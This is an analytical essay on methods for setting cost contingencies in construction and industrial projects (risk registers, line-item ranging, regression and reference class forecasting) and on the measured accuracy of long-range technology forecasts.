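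A more basic problem is that a team can only quantify the risks it has thought of. Dutch flood defence projects therefore add a second contingency for the others. Hoseini, Bosch-Rekveldt and Hertogh (2020) studied 29 of these projects in *Cost Contingency and Cost Evolvement of Construction Projects in the Preconstruction Phase*. The project teams summed probability times cost for the risks they had identified, then added a percentage of the base cost, typically 5% to 10%, for those they hadn't. They chose that percentage from experience, so even with a risk register, a good part of the contingency was still set by custom.

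This second contingency grew as the design progressed. Hoseini and colleagues had expected it to shrink, since a team that knows more about its project should have fewer surprises left. They suggest inexperience, organisational culture or pessimism as reasons for the growth. A more charitable reading is that the teams kept running into things they hadn't foreseen and reasonably expected more.

Some evidence suggests that listing a project's risks helps in setting its contingency. In 1993 the Hong Kong government began to require its public works departments to replace the customary percentage with a method called Estimating using Risk Analysis, in which the project team lists the risks, estimates an average cost for each and adds them up. *Using Risk Analysis to Determine Construction Project Contingencies* (Mak and Picken, 2000) compared 287 projects that had not used the method with 45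 that had. The contingencies based on risk analysis were more consistent and closer to what the projects eventually needed.

Nobody assigned those projects to a method at random. The 45 were an early group under a new policy, their estimators knew that people were watching, and the projects may have been easier. It is also hard to tell whether the arithmetic helped or whether it was enough to make someone write down a reason for each sum. I expect any benefit from writing down reasons to fade once filling in the form becomes routine.

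### Line-item ranging

Line-item ranging looks more rigorous than either of these methods. The estimator asks the experts for a low and a high value for each cost in the base estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines these ranges into an S curve. The method became popular in the 1980s, when companies began to sell simulation software that worked inside a spreadsheet.

Hollmann cites research by IPA, a firm that studies industrial projects, which found that line-item ranging produces a contingency of about 9%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, regardless of the project's actual risks. Some variation in final cost is unpredictable, so even excellent experts would set fairly similar contingencies for projects whose final costs turned out very different. But experts who could distinguish risky projects from safe ones at all should set larger contingencies for the risky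 ones.

One fault makes the range of total costs too narrow, and a separate fault puts the middle of the range in the wrong place.

The range is too narrow because the simulation usually treats the items as independent. Take 100 items that cost 10 million each, with a standard deviation of 2 million, or 20%. The total is 1,000 million. If the items all have the same standard deviation σ, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total for n items is:

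σ(total) = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With no correlation, the standard deviation of the total is 2 million × √100, or 20 million, which is 2% of the total. Each item is quite uncertain, but overruns on some items almost cancel underruns on others. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 2 million × √(100 × 30.7), or about 111 million, which is 11% of the total. The table shows how each case affects the budget if the total roughly follows a normal distribution.

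| Correlation between items | Standard deviation of total | Extra money for P80 | Extra money for P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million (2%) | 17 million | 26 million |
| 0.1 | 66 million (7%) | 56 million | 85 million |
| 0.3 | 111 million (11%) | 93 million | 142 million |
| 1 | 200 million (20%) | 168 million | 256 million |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which most people would struggle to notice, more than triples the standard deviation. Costs on a building site are often correlated. A busy construction market raises the price of both concrete and hired machinery, and slow workers make every task that uses labour more expensive.

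Experts would struggle to state the correlations. Few people can judge even one reliably, and the Commonwealth of Australia points out that 50 items have 1,225 pairs and 1,000 items have 499,500. It suggests running the simulation twice, once with no correlation and once with perfect correlation, to see how much correlation changes the result. In its example, 90% of the simulated totals fall between $952 million and $1,124 million if the costs are independent. With perfect correlation, only 40% fall in that range, and the P90 budget is $124 million higher.

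At P50, however, the two curves in that example are almost the same, because correlation widens the spread of the total cost without changing its mean. Ignoring it can make a P80 or P90 budget far too low, but that can't explain why large plants need a 31% contingency at P50 when a simulation gives 9%.

The middle of the curve depends on the low and high values that the experts give. Suppose they say that each of the 100 items could cost from 10% less to 40% more than its estimate, with the estimate as the most likely value. The mean of that triangular distribution is 10% above the estimate. If the items are independent, the simulation gives a contingency of about 10% at P50 and 11.4% at P90. It would give the same contingencies for a warehouse and for a plant with an untested process if the experts used the same habitual range for both.

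To get a contingency of 31% this way, the team would have to say that the typical item could cost 103% more than the estimate. A sensible engineer wouldn't say that about a pump, and rightly so. Big overruns mostly come from things the list leaves out, such as equipment that nobody realised the plant would need, or from a problem such as a late redesign that affects half the list at once, rather than from individual items costing more than expected. Line-item ranging doesn't account for these causes. In Hollmann's view, it measures how confident the team is in its pricing of the work as drawn, and teams feel about equally confident in that on every project.

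The Commonwealth of Australia repeats a more cynical suggestion, that the method reliably produces the contingency management expects. This is easy to believe, because a team that knows its managers regard 10% as normal can adjust a few ranges and rerun the simulation, and the final report will look just as scientific.

AACE International still recommends ranging for some purposes. Its guide limits the method to projects with a well-defined scope, no new technology and little complexity. A 9% contingency has a decent chance of being right on such projects anyway. AACE also advises teams facing critical risks specific to their project not to rely on ranging alone.

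The Commonwealth of Australia prefers a method in which experts give ranges for the causes of cost changes instead of for individual cost items. For example, an expert might say that labour productivity could add between 5% and 30% to every cost that depends on labour. The simulation then applies a single draw for productivity to all of those costs, so they rise and fall together without anyone having to state a correlation. Few projects need more than about 20 such inputs. This method should fix the narrow range and gives experts a better question to answer, but it doesn't correct for experts who underestimate how bad productivity could get.

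### A comparison on 1,500 finished projects

In 2004, Burroughs and Juntima compared four ways of setting contingency: a predetermined percentage, an expert's judgement, simulation, and regression, which fits an equation to the outcomes of past projects. According to Baccarini's review, they had data on 1,500 industrial facilities that cost from less than $1 million to more than $1.5 billion, about half of them completed after January 2000.

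Each project's score is the absolute difference between the contingency it had and the contingency it used, both as percentages. A project that sets aside 50% and uses 20% scores 30, and lower is better. A surplus and a shortfall of the same size get the same score, which makes sense for judging accuracy, although most owners would much prefer the surplus.

According to the Commonwealth of Australia's summary, line-item ranging did worse than every other method, including the predetermined percentage, when a project's scope was poorly defined. It was both less accurate and less well calibrated. The regression equation had a median error of 7 percentage points, meaning that half the errors were larger. That figure probably somewhat understates the error to expect on new projects if it comes from the same projects that Burroughs and Juntima used to fit the equation.

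When a project's scope is vague, hours of expert discussion and a simulation can do worse than a fixed percentage from a company manual, because ranging only covers the items already in the estimate and much of the eventual cost isn't there yet. A company that has always added 20% to early estimates has had some chance to notice that 10% wasn't enough. If ranging gives 9% for nearly every project, the company's percentage only has to be roughly right to be more accurate.

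Companies chose their own methods, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. They may have reserved simulation for projects they considered especially risky, which would make it look worse than it is. Comparing projects with a similar level of definition only partly removes this problem, since those projects can still differ in size and technology.

The result counts against line-item ranging, not against expert judgement in general. The method relies on people's answers to a question that their experience doesn't help with, and then on arithmetic that assumes the main danger is absent. An expert who directly estimates that a project will need a 25% contingency avoids both faults.

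### What software estimates show about experts

Researchers have studied how software developers estimate the hours a task will take much more closely than they have studied builders' estimates. Developers often make these estimates many times a year. The psychology of estimating should be similar in both fields, but a developer usually finds out within weeks how long the work took, while an engineer on a large plant may wait five years.

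Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004) found in *Better Sure than Safe?* that software professionals gave effort ranges that were far too narrow for the confidence they claimed. In studies of this kind, ranges given with 90% confidence typically contain the actual effort only 60% to 70% of the time. If errors follow a normal distribution, a range that captures 65% of outcomes would have to be about three quarters wider to capture 90%.

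Experts give ranges that are too narrow partly because the people who receive them prefer narrow ones. Managers tend to take a wide range as a sign that the developer doesn't know the job, even though an honest expert facing an uncertain task should give one. The same pressure presumably acts on an engineer who is asked in front of colleagues for the highest plausible cost of a foundation, and a simulation that uses such answers will also produce too narrow a range.

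Experts do much better on the central estimate. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed 16 studies that compared experts with formal models, which calculate effort from inputs such as program size and team experience. The experts were more accurate on average in ten of the studies. They tended to do better when nobody had calibrated the model to the organisation using it, or when they knew something important that the model left out.

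The experts' lead in ten of 16 studies isn't decisive, because they would lead in ten or more about 23% of the time if experts and models were equally good. The review supports the claim that experts can match models, which is surprising because simple formulas beat expert judgement in many other fields. It covers estimates of hours, though, and provides little evidence about how much to hold in reserve.

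Barry Boehm, who created COCOMO, one of the best-known formal models of software cost, defended formal models in a published debate with Jørgensen, *Software Development Effort Estimation* (2009). He argued that a model contains information about which factors raise the cost and by how much. A manager can change the size of the program or the experience of the team and see how the estimate changes. Managers can't do this with an expert's single number, and it is hard to tell afterwards which assumption was wrong.

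This is a good argument for having a model, but it doesn't answer Jørgensen's point about accuracy, because a transparent model can still be wrong for a company whose projects are very different from those used to build it. Both men were inclined to combine the methods, so they disagreed less than the debate format implied. In the four studies from Jørgensen's review that tested a combination, it was on average about as accurate as the best of the other methods. An estimator who doesn't know in advance which method will be best for a project therefore has a good reason to use both.

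## Contingencies set from the outcomes of past projects

Planners can also set a contingency with a formal model if they have records of what earlier projects cost. One method uses regression to predict cost growth from features they can observe early, such as how new the technology is. Reference class forecasting is cruder because it uses only how far similar projects overran.

### RAND's study of first-of-a-kind plants

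In the late 1970s the US government was preparing to subsidise plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale, and their estimated cost kept rising. The Department of Energy paid RAND, a research organisation, to find out why. Too few fuel plants existed to analyse, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) drew on data from 34 companies about 44 broadly similar chemical, oil and mineral plants. Its cost analysis used 106 estimates for 40 of the plants, made at various stages of their development.

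They divided each estimate by the plant's final cost in constant prices, so a ratio of 1 means a perfect estimate and 0.5 means the plant cost twice as much as expected. They also removed the effects of strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the plant was meant to produce. The ratio averaged 0.49 for estimates made during early research and 0.93 for those made once engineering was complete. Cost engineers at the time expected even the earliest estimates to be right on average, give or take 40%.

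The equation that fitted best was:

estimate ÷ final cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111L − kP

- N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on steps nobody has used commercially.
- I is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble impurities caused during development.
- C is the number of linked process steps in the plant.
- L is the percentage of three items (land, initial stocks and staff costs before opening) that the estimate covers.
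- P is project definition, from 2 if the engineering and site studies are complete to 8 if nobody has started them.
- k is 0.0401, or 0.0636 if the process is still in research and development.

Poor project definition lowers the ratio about as much as unproven technology does. The ratio is 0.30 lower for a plant made entirely of new steps than for one with none. Going from the best project definition to the worst lowers it by 0.24, or by 0.38 if the process is still in development.

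Suppose a company estimates that a plant will cost $100 million. Half of that is for new steps, impurities caused moderate trouble (a rating of 3), and the plant has six process steps. The estimate covers one of the three items, definition is a poor 6, and the process has already worked in a large demonstration. The equation gives:

1.122 − 0.149 − 0.064 − 0.068 + 0.037 − 0.241 = 0.637

The plant should therefore cost about $100 million ÷ 0.637, or $157 million. The equation's standard error is 0.083, so if the errors are roughly normal, the ratio has an 80% chance of being above 0.567. The P80 cost is then $100 million ÷ 0.567, or $176 million. The company needs to add $57 million for a P50 budget and $76 million for P80, on top of any contingency already in its estimate.

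If the company had estimated the same $100 million after enough site and engineering work to lower P to 3, the expected cost would be $132 million. That work makes the estimate more trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily make the plant cheaper and may well raise the estimate.

The equation explained 83% of the variation in the ratio. It came within 5 points for 50 of the 106 estimates and within 15 points for 100 of them. These figures overstate the equation's accuracy, because Merrow and colleagues tried many versions of it on the same data, and a single plant could supply as many as five estimates. They also collected the impurity ratings after the plants had been built, so engineers who remembered a painful project may have given it a higher rating. Merrow and colleagues advised companies to fit their own equations instead of relying on these exact numbers.

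The data don't include the size of each company's contingency, so they don't show whether companies typically allowed 10% or 25%. Estimators commonly allowed somewhat more for new processes, but the estimates were still too low on average at every stage. In a number of cases managers rejected an estimate as too high, and the estimators usually responded by cutting the contingency and making more optimistic assumptions. The reduced estimates were routinely further from the final cost than the ones they replaced. Merrow and colleagues left these cases out, so the equation may well underestimate cost growth when managers have pushed an estimate down.

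An equation fitted to one kind of project may not work for another. *Construction Cost Growth for New Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities* (Kubic, 2014) describes a later regression by Merrow on 47 very large projects, which on average cost 1.88 times the estimate made at the start of detailed design. The regression explained 80% of the variation, almost as much as the 1981 equation. But its best predictor was how much trouble a project had with regulation, whereas the earlier study had found unexpected regulatory changes to be a fairly minor cause of growth.

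### From the outside view to an official table

RAND gathered about 400 items of information on each plant, which few organisations could do, but reference class forecasting needs only an estimate and a final cost for each past project. The method comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that neglecting how similar cases turned out is perhaps the main source of error in forecasting. A planner who takes the "outside view" starts from the record of similar projects instead of working through the details of the project at hand, which is the "inside view".

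*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, which its members predicted would take 18 to 30 months but which took eight years. After the team made its forecasts, Kahneman asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and none of the others had taken less than seven years. The expert already knew this when giving a forecast in the same range as everyone else's.

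To set a contingency, a forecaster chooses a class of similar finished projects, lists their percentage overruns from smallest to largest, and decides what risk of overrun to accept. If a one-in-five risk is acceptable, the forecaster finds the overrun that 80% of the projects stayed below and increases the new estimate by that overrun. This increase is called an uplift.

Britain adopted the method first. The Treasury made it compulsory for major projects in 2003, and the Department for Transport published uplifts for its own sector the next year, in Flyvbjerg (2004), *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, though it never caught on in the United States. The British uplifts included these:

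| Type of project | P50 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 83% |

The consultancy Arup was an early user of the rail uplifts, applying them in its review of the business case for a second tram line in Edinburgh. Flyvbjerg (2006) reports in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that the promoters had added £64 million, or 25%, to their base estimate of £255 million for contingency and optimism. The uplifts gave £357 million at P50 (255 × 1.40) and £400 million at P80 (255 × 1.57). Judging by the past rail projects behind the uplifts, the promoters' £319 million had less than an even chance of being enough.

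An uplift is only correct for the kind of estimate it was calculated from. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* points out that the department's later research compared final costs with estimates that left out contingency. An uplift of 20% from that research therefore doesn't mean that railways went 20% over budget, and a planner who adds it to an estimate that already includes contingency will count the same risks twice. The department has since replaced the 2004 figures with new ones from the consultancy Oxford Global Projects. It also publishes the full curves in its *TAG: optimism bias workbook*, so planners are no longer limited to a few percentiles.

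### Whether the methods predicted better

Two studies compared these methods with a fixed percentage. In the table, a positive error means projects went over budget. I calculated the last column from the published figures. It combines bias and spread into a typical miss, √(mean² + standard deviation²).

| Study and method | Projects | Mean error | Standard deviation | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
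| Australia: reference class blended with fixed contingency | 36 | −9.7% | 14.5 | 17 |
| Australia: fixed contingency | 38 | +3.9% | 10.1 | 11 |
| Australia: risk workshop and simulation | 11 | −3.5% | 6.0 | 7 |
| Saudi Arabia: fixed 10% | 60 | +33.2% | 22.7 | 40 |
| Saudi Arabia: reference class, P50 | 60 | +10.5% | 17.2 | 20 |
| Saudi Arabia: reference class, P90 | 60 | +1.4% | 15.6 | 16 |
| Saudi Arabia: regression | 60 | −11.5% | 15.6 | 19 |

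The Australian figures come from *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010). A state road authority required its estimators to add 10% to 20% to a detailed estimate, a range it had derived from past projects, and to check the result against historical data. About three quarters of the projects finished within budget. Liu and colleagues consider this hybrid approach an improvement on fixed contingency because owners prefer an underspend, although its errors were the largest of the three approaches.

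The comparison is also unfair to the blend. The figures for fixed contingency came from a questionnaire sent to 200 project managers, of whom 41 replied, and managers whose projects went badly had little reason to respond. Respondents could also measure the overrun from a budget they had revised with the client. The 11 workshop projects were all water schemes estimated by one team. I conclude only that the road authority's range was somewhat too generous for its own roads.

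The Saudi results look better for both newer methods. In *Developing Risk-Based Cost Contingency Estimation Model*, Allahaim, Liu and Kong surveyed 160 managers of infrastructure projects, fitted a regression to 100 of the cases and tested it on the other 60. A fixed 10% contingency left an average overrun of 33%. The P50 uplift cut that to about 10%, and some overrun is normal with a P50 budget.

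The P90 result is suspicious. If nine projects in ten had stayed within budget, the average project should have cost well under its budget, but the average was slightly over. Either the reference class was a poor match for the test projects or the uplift wasn't really a P90.

Allahaim and colleagues prefer their regression, which had an average percentage error of 15.8%, compared with 25.2% for the reference class. But the regression overestimated by about as much as the P50 uplift underestimated, and the typical size of the error was about the same for both. The regression used managers' ratings of how often problems such as design changes occur, and it explained only about 30% of the variation in overruns. A manager who has just been through an overrun will probably rate those problems as more frequent, and an estimator can't have that information before construction starts.

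*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on official use of this method, covering 107 major projects in Britain and the United States. The average British overrun was 38% before the method became compulsory and 5% afterwards. British projects exceeded their target probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects, which didn't use the method, fell short of theirs by 17%.

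Because the government no longer holds the records, the 38% comes from a 2002 review of many kinds of large public purchases, while the later British sample consists of 39 transport projects. A bigger budget also reduces the overrun even if the final cost stays the same. A project with an estimate of 100 and a final cost of 138 overruns by 38%, but if the budget includes an uplift of 31%, the same project overruns by only 5%. The fall in overruns is useful to a finance ministry that wants to know what it will have to pay, but it doesn't show that projects became cheaper to build.

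Other evidence is favourable but limited. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found several in which the method beat conventional estimates, including a study of 420 Turkish buildings. In related work, reference class forecasting was the most accurate method early in a project, but regression and another statistical model did better once the design was finished. We should expect this, because the finished drawings contain information that the reference class lacks. A study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt the method, perhaps because the existing estimates were already quite accurate.

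Most of these are back-tests, in which researchers apply the method to projects that have already finished. As Park notes, back-tests can't show how planners behave when they know that someone will adjust their figures. The method has also failed at least once in real use. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, found that reference class forecasting gave an inaccurate estimate for Denmark's programme to replace its railway signals, though a single inaccurate estimate can't refute a probabilistic method.

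### Objections

The choice of class can change the uplift a lot. On an estimate of £1 billion for a metro that runs mostly through tunnels, the P50 uplift is £400 million if the metro counts as a railway and £230 million if it counts as a tunnel. At P90 the tunnel class gives the higher figure. A promoter who wants a low budget can argue for whichever class gives the lower uplift. The British guidance limits this by fixing the classes in advance (metros count as rail), but it therefore groups projects that may differ in important ways.

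Rare projects may have no adequate reference class. With 20 past projects, a supposed P80 budget could easily be a P71 or a P89, because the standard error of its probability is about 9 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20)). Liu and colleagues doubt that a single country will ever have enough nuclear plants or large desalination plants for statistical analysis. Adding foreign projects makes the class larger but its projects less similar.

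Relying on one apparently close match can be worse than having no reference class. In 2005, a plant to turn natural gas into liquid fuel at Escravos in Nigeria was planned to cost $1.7 billion. Kubic thinks the estimators started from a plant in Qatar with the same technology and capacity, which cost $1.2 billion. But the Qatari plant was inside an industrial complex that already had many of the supporting facilities, and building in Nigeria is far more expensive. By 2014 the cost of Escravos had reached $10 billion. An older South African plant of similar size, built on an empty site, had cost about $5.5 billion in 2013 prices and would have been a much better warning.

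Uplifts may also encourage spending, since managers tend to use up spare contingency. Promoters can cancel out an uplift in advance by lowering their estimates. A promoter who wants a final budget of £100 million and knows the uplift will be 40% can submit an estimate of £71 million. Kahneman told Park that the method should reduce deliberate understatement as well as honest optimism, provided an independent agency does the checking. Flyvbjerg is less hopeful about cases where politics is the main cause of the error. An independent check should catch the £71 million estimate, but would probably miss one that is 5% too low.

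The owner can deal with the spending problem by giving the project manager a P50 budget and controlling the rest separately. This works only if the owner is willing to refuse requests for that money.

Local Transport Today's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) reports a different concern from the professional body for Britain's actuaries, which warned that very large allowances distort comparisons between projects. If a road and a railway each have an estimated cost of 100 and benefits of 200, the P50 uplifts lower the ratio of benefit to cost from 2 to 1.74 for the road and 1.43 for the railway. I don't think this is a distortion if railways do overrun more, but it is unfair to a railway whose estimators were unusually careful, because the table gives it the same uplift as other railways.

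Hollmann argues that the method accepts poor practice. If a company often starts building before it has finished the design, its reference class will contain many large overruns, and the resulting uplift will fund the same mistakes on the next project. Defenders can reply that a finance ministry has to budget for the organisation it actually has, and that an optimistic planner would also promise to manage the next project better. The defenders are right about forecasting, but an average overrun doesn't show managers what to fix.

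This objection largely does not apply to regression. For the $100 million plant above, the equation cuts the contingency at P50 from $57 million to $32 million if the estimate rests on better site and engineering work. The company can make this reduction before construction starts, and can also use the equation to identify which improvement to make.

### What is left for experts

Someone still has to choose the reference class, check that the old figures are comparable and supply ratings such as the one for impurities. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing a class takes "both art and science", and that finding projects with valid data is the hardest part.

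Experts also have to decide whether the new project is riskier than others in its class. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) assumes by default that a new project will do no better or worse than past ones, but allows adjustments. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, does the same. Adjustments can reintroduce the original optimism, since nearly every team can find a reason why its project is special.

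One safeguard is to move the expert's prediction towards the class average, by an amount that depends on how reliable such predictions have been:

adjusted overrun = class average + r × (expert's prediction − class average)

Here r is the correlation between experts' past predictions and the outcomes, and the formula assumes that the two vary by similar amounts. Suppose past projects in a class overran by 40% on average and an expert expects 10% for the new project. If r is 0.3, the adjusted figure is 31%. If r is 0, as it may have been for the contingencies on Baccarini's 48 Australian road projects, the figure stays at 40% whatever the expert expects. Few organisations could calculate their own r, because that requires records of the predictions as well as the final costs.

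Experts have a clearer advantage with risks specific to one project, such as a contaminated site or a supplier in financial trouble. The Commonwealth of Australia describes a hybrid method that uses regression for "systemic" risks, such as poor project definition or an inexperienced team, while experts estimate the probability and cost of the few large risks specific to the project. The experts have to leave out ordinary bad weather and routine delays if the overruns used to fit the regression already include them.

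## How often long-range technology forecasts came true

Few people keep records of how technology forecasts turned out, so researchers have gone back to old books and reports and counted how many predictions came true. The success rates they found range from 3% to 76%. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the gap comes from which predictions the researchers chose and what they counted as success.

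### The main retrospective studies

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions that Americans made in those five decades. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true by the 1970s, when even the newest were more than 30 years old. General technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field made none. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so assuming no change, which is usually right over a year or two, appears to be unreliable over several decades.

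In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight judges to rate each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the 100 did. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication passed, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

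The Tauri Group, an American consultancy, checked about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. It also reports statistical evidence that the longer forecasts did worse than random guesses.

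Part of the firm later became Bryce Space and Technology, which repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy using only forecasts of ten years or more. The team drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents and established the outcomes of 435 (Mullins, 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy and the environment. By the same 30% rule, 152 of the 435 (35%) succeeded, including 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37%).

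*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports much higher accuracy. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

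The graders counted a technology as available if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had fully tested it, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon in quantity, so sales would be a poor test of whether it was ready. But the rule is easy to meet. One of the 81 statements was that tanks would have laser-guided munitions, and Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to grade and removed caveats, so that "possible if the research succeeds" became "will be available".

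They also describe a smaller study, by Parente and Anderson-Parente, that is easier to interpret. It covers 18 scenarios for mental health care written in 1981, nine predicted to happen and nine predicted not to. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had turned out right. Tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in 20. Coin tossing is a weak comparison, though, if most imagined changes never happen, because always predicting "no" would also tend to beat it.

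### Science fiction writers and famous futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to test his critics' reply that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong. He chose these three because they were famous for their stories, so he was less likely to be picking people remembered for being right.

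Arb searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction for predictions and hired contractors to score them. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Its hit rate leaves out predictions that the graders called ambiguous or a near miss. The last column of the table shows the hit rate if these count as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, ambiguous left out | Hit rate, ambiguous counted as wrong |
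|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky considers this a reasonable record for people who put little effort into forecasting. He was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars. Heinlein did badly, and some of his correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

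Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Heinlein got 1 of 17 right, Asimov 10 of 21, and Clarke 14 of 24 (58%). Clarke's result is better than his overall rate, even though hard predictions shouldn't come true more often than easy ones. With only 24 cases this may be luck, but the graders knew the outcomes, so hindsight may also have distorted their difficulty ratings.

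A stricter grader started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found far lower success rates. Patrick Dixon, who writes about business trends, scored 10%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% (4 of 59) and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Several others had made too few clear predictions to score. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% (127 of 147).

Volunteers have also graded the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. According to Karnofsky, the predictions for 2009 were split about evenly between true or weakly true and false or weakly false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

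### Why the graders disagree

Another of Asimov's predictions from 1964 shows how much a forecast's grade depends on the grading rules. He wrote that by 2014 transparent cubes for three-dimensional viewing would be "making their appearance", and that a life-size one would show ballet at that year's World's Fair. Arb's graders marked this prediction wrong. There was no World's Fair in 2014, and nobody had such a cube at home.

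Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the grader would ask only whether anyone had tested, sold or tried out such a device by 2014. In the early 2000s, companies were already selling displays that produced a three-dimensional image inside a glass dome. Instead of 0, a grader could reasonably give the same forecast 1 for the basic technology, or 0.5 because the displays were small and domed.

Hit rates also depend on how ambiguous predictions are counted. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this right, but agreed to change it to ambiguous after an objection from a reader who would have marked it wrong. Karnofsky's hit rate leaves out ambiguous predictions, whereas the stricter grader counts a near miss as a miss. Of Asimov's predictions about what technology would be able to do, Arb's graders marked 11 right,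 4 wrong and 8 ambiguous. Asimov's hit rate is 73% if the ambiguous ones are left out and 48% if they count as wrong.

Graders also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb gave credit for a statement that something "may well" happen, which the stricter grader refused to score because no outcome could prove it false. Most of the three writers' predictions had no date, so Arb usually supplied one using the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

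When a technology arrives early, the forecast can count as right or wrong, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose someone in 1964 predicts a technology for 1984, and it arrives in 1976. The forecast fails under Bryce's 30% rule, which allows six years on either side of the target date. Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because they accepted anything that existed by the target date.

When several people grade the same list, the result can depend on how we combine their grades. Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 cast 52% of their votes for "false". If we instead average the votes on each prediction, 32 of the 105 round to "false" and 3 to "true". Most of the rest fall in between because the volunteers disagreed or gave partial credit.

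Graders using similar rules don't fully agree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model re-grade one of Asimov's newspaper articles with broadly the same scoring system as Arb's. The model gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten predictions both graded, and it was generally harsher. Spicer had already adjusted the model's instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's, so a new grader would probably agree less often.

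The choice of forecasters explains some of the remaining gap. Kurzweil and Kaku became known as futurists partly for making bold predictions, while the military forecasts mostly described weapons that somebody was already trying to build. The difference between 7% and 76% is therefore very weak evidence of who had the better judgement.

### Trend extrapolation and expert opinion

Comparisons within one study are safer because the same team applied the same rule to every forecast. The Bryce study has the most useful data on forecasting methods. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The last column covers only events that eventually happened and excludes a few extreme errors.

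| Method | Succeeded | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation of measured trends | 38 of 80 (48%) | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative analysis of trends | 15 of 37 (41%) | 7.3 years |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 of 109 (38%) | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 (30%) | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 (16%) | 10.1 years |

Trend extrapolation succeeded about three times as often as expert opinion. Mullins calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 10,000 if the forecasts were independent. The difference between trend extrapolation and models could easily be due to chance.

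But the forecasts were not independent. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single 1964 RAND report, whose experts had to predict when there would be general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, or when weather forecasts would become reliable. Half of the trend forecasts came from a 1969 United Nations report on urban and rural population up to 2000. These were easier to make, because most of the people who would be adults in 2000 were already alive. The expert and trend forecasts in the table therefore differ in the difficulty of their questions as much as in their methods.

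The success rate for trend extrapolation also depends heavily on a NASA report on space, where it was 68% (19 of 28). It was about 43% in the population report (17 of 40) and 20% in a report on agriculture (2 of 10). Without the NASA report, the method's overall rate falls to 37%, no better than the rate for models.

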